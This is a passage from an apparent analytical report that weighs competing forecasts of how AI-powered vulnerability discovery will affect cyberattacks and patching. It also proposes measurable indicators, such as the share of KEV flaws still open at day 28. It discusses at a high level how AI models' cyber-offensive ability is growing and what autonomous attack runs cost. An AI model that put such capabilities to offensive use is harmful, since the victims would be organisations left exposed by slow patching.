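The true share could also be lower, because Moody's data predate Mythos Preview and owners may have patched faster since. If the publicity cut the half-life to 40 days, only 13% of machines would still be unpatched after 120 days and 3% after 210. Laptops and browsers that update themselves were already being patched faster than that. But nothing published yet shows that owners of servers and network equipment have sped up this much.

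### Competing forecasts

Anthropic and Google expect a dangerous period followed by safer software. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), Google Cloud's chief operating officer, expects more mass exploitation and ransomware until developers build AI checks into their work, after which code will be harder to exploit than ever. Anthropic also expects software to become safer because developers will catch flaws before shipping them. Both companies sell tools for this work, but their reasoning holds as long as AI removes old flaws faster than programmers, or their AI assistants, add new ones.

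The length of the transition is much less clear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, looks back on the wave of disclosures in October that included PHP2Shell. He expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. He thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working, as more people and money go into patching.

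Another forecast is that organisations that patch slowly will suffer repeated outbreaks while others become safer. Moody's comes close to this view. Poireault reports that Moody's sees the greatest credit risk in organisations with weak patching, and that cheaper attacks could make small and mid-sized firms worth attacking. Murphy and Stone's argument about neglected organisations also supports this forecast. Better code would not end these outbreaks quickly, because owners would still have to install fixes for old flaws.

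Moody's thinks high computing costs and limited access to the best models still hold back large autonomous campaigns, but probably won't for long. Cost may already be a weak barrier to campaigns that use less capable models. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with two Claude models.

A lasting rise in attacks would have to continue even after software improved. The case for such a rise is that AI lowers the cost of every stage of an attack. Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheaper bug finding does not give attackers a proportional gain, because they can use stolen passwords, deception or insiders instead of exploits. The same options mean that attackers who lose their exploits may switch to other methods. In the small-firm model, harm rises as AI improves, but defenders never respond, so the model cannot show that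 the rise would last.

Each of these forecasts can be right for different victims. A bank with automatic updates may see a short surge while a school with an old server suffers repeated outbreaks. The table lists suggested things to watch.

| Quantity | Recent value | Temporary surge | Outbreaks among slow patchers | Lasting rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEV instances open at day 28 | 35% | Falls below 27%, the best year so far | May fall, but day 182 stays near 13% | No clear prediction |
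| Time from patch to mass attack | 5 days for PaperCut | Fewer mass attacks, at any speed | Stays at days or weeks | Often under a day |
| Victims per campaign | 395 organisations for PaperCut | Falls | Stays high, nearly all long unpatched | Rises among prompt patchers too |
| Microsoft's monthly fixes | 1,094 in November | Fall for a year while models improve | May fall | May fall |
| Successful attacks by all methods | No reliable total | Return to earlier levels | Rise mainly at slow patchers | Keep rising everywhere |

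The share open at day 28 is the best measured of these, but it is not enough on its own. It could fall to 20% because more laptops update themselves, while the servers that attackers want stay open for a year. A forecaster should therefore also track the share open at day 182 and separate servers from laptops. The number of fixes is also ambiguous, because it can fall when few flaws are left or when reviewers cannot keep up. A growing queue of unfixed reports would point to overloaded reviewers.

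The number of victims varies so much between campaigns that PaperCut might be an exception. The median victim count of the ten largest campaigns each year would be more informative. Investigators would also need to record how long each victim had gone without installing the patch. If most had gone months, faster patching by ordinary owners would have prevented the harm, but if most had gone only two days, owners would need protections that work before a patch arrives.

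### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI's cyber capabilities have mostly been too low. AISI tracks the length of the longest tasks that AI completes reliably, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then exceeded the earlier projections. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold with an 8-month doubling time and 5.9-fold with a 4.7-month one.

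Anthropic was better at predicting what models would do than how quickly people would fix the flaws the models found. In April it predicted that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that they have for network attacks. In May it expected many more open-source patches to land soon, but that prediction has been less accurate, judging by VulnCheck's count.

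deSouza predicted more mass exploitation within a year, and Google's later count of exploited flaws rose as expected. But deSouza put the emphasis on cheaper zero-days, while Google attributed the increase to quick attacks on selected flaws, with no surge in zero-days.

Forecasts of harm itself are harder to score. The warnings from Google, Anthropic and Moody's give no number of victims or sum of money, and the small-firm ransomware model's range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. Lambert also cautions that thefts from cryptocurrency companies are a poor sign of new harm from AI, since that industry has a long history of them. Forecasters could avoid these problems by specifying a quantity, a range and a date, such as a forecast that between 30% and 40% of KEV instances listed in the year to October 2027 will still be open on day 28.
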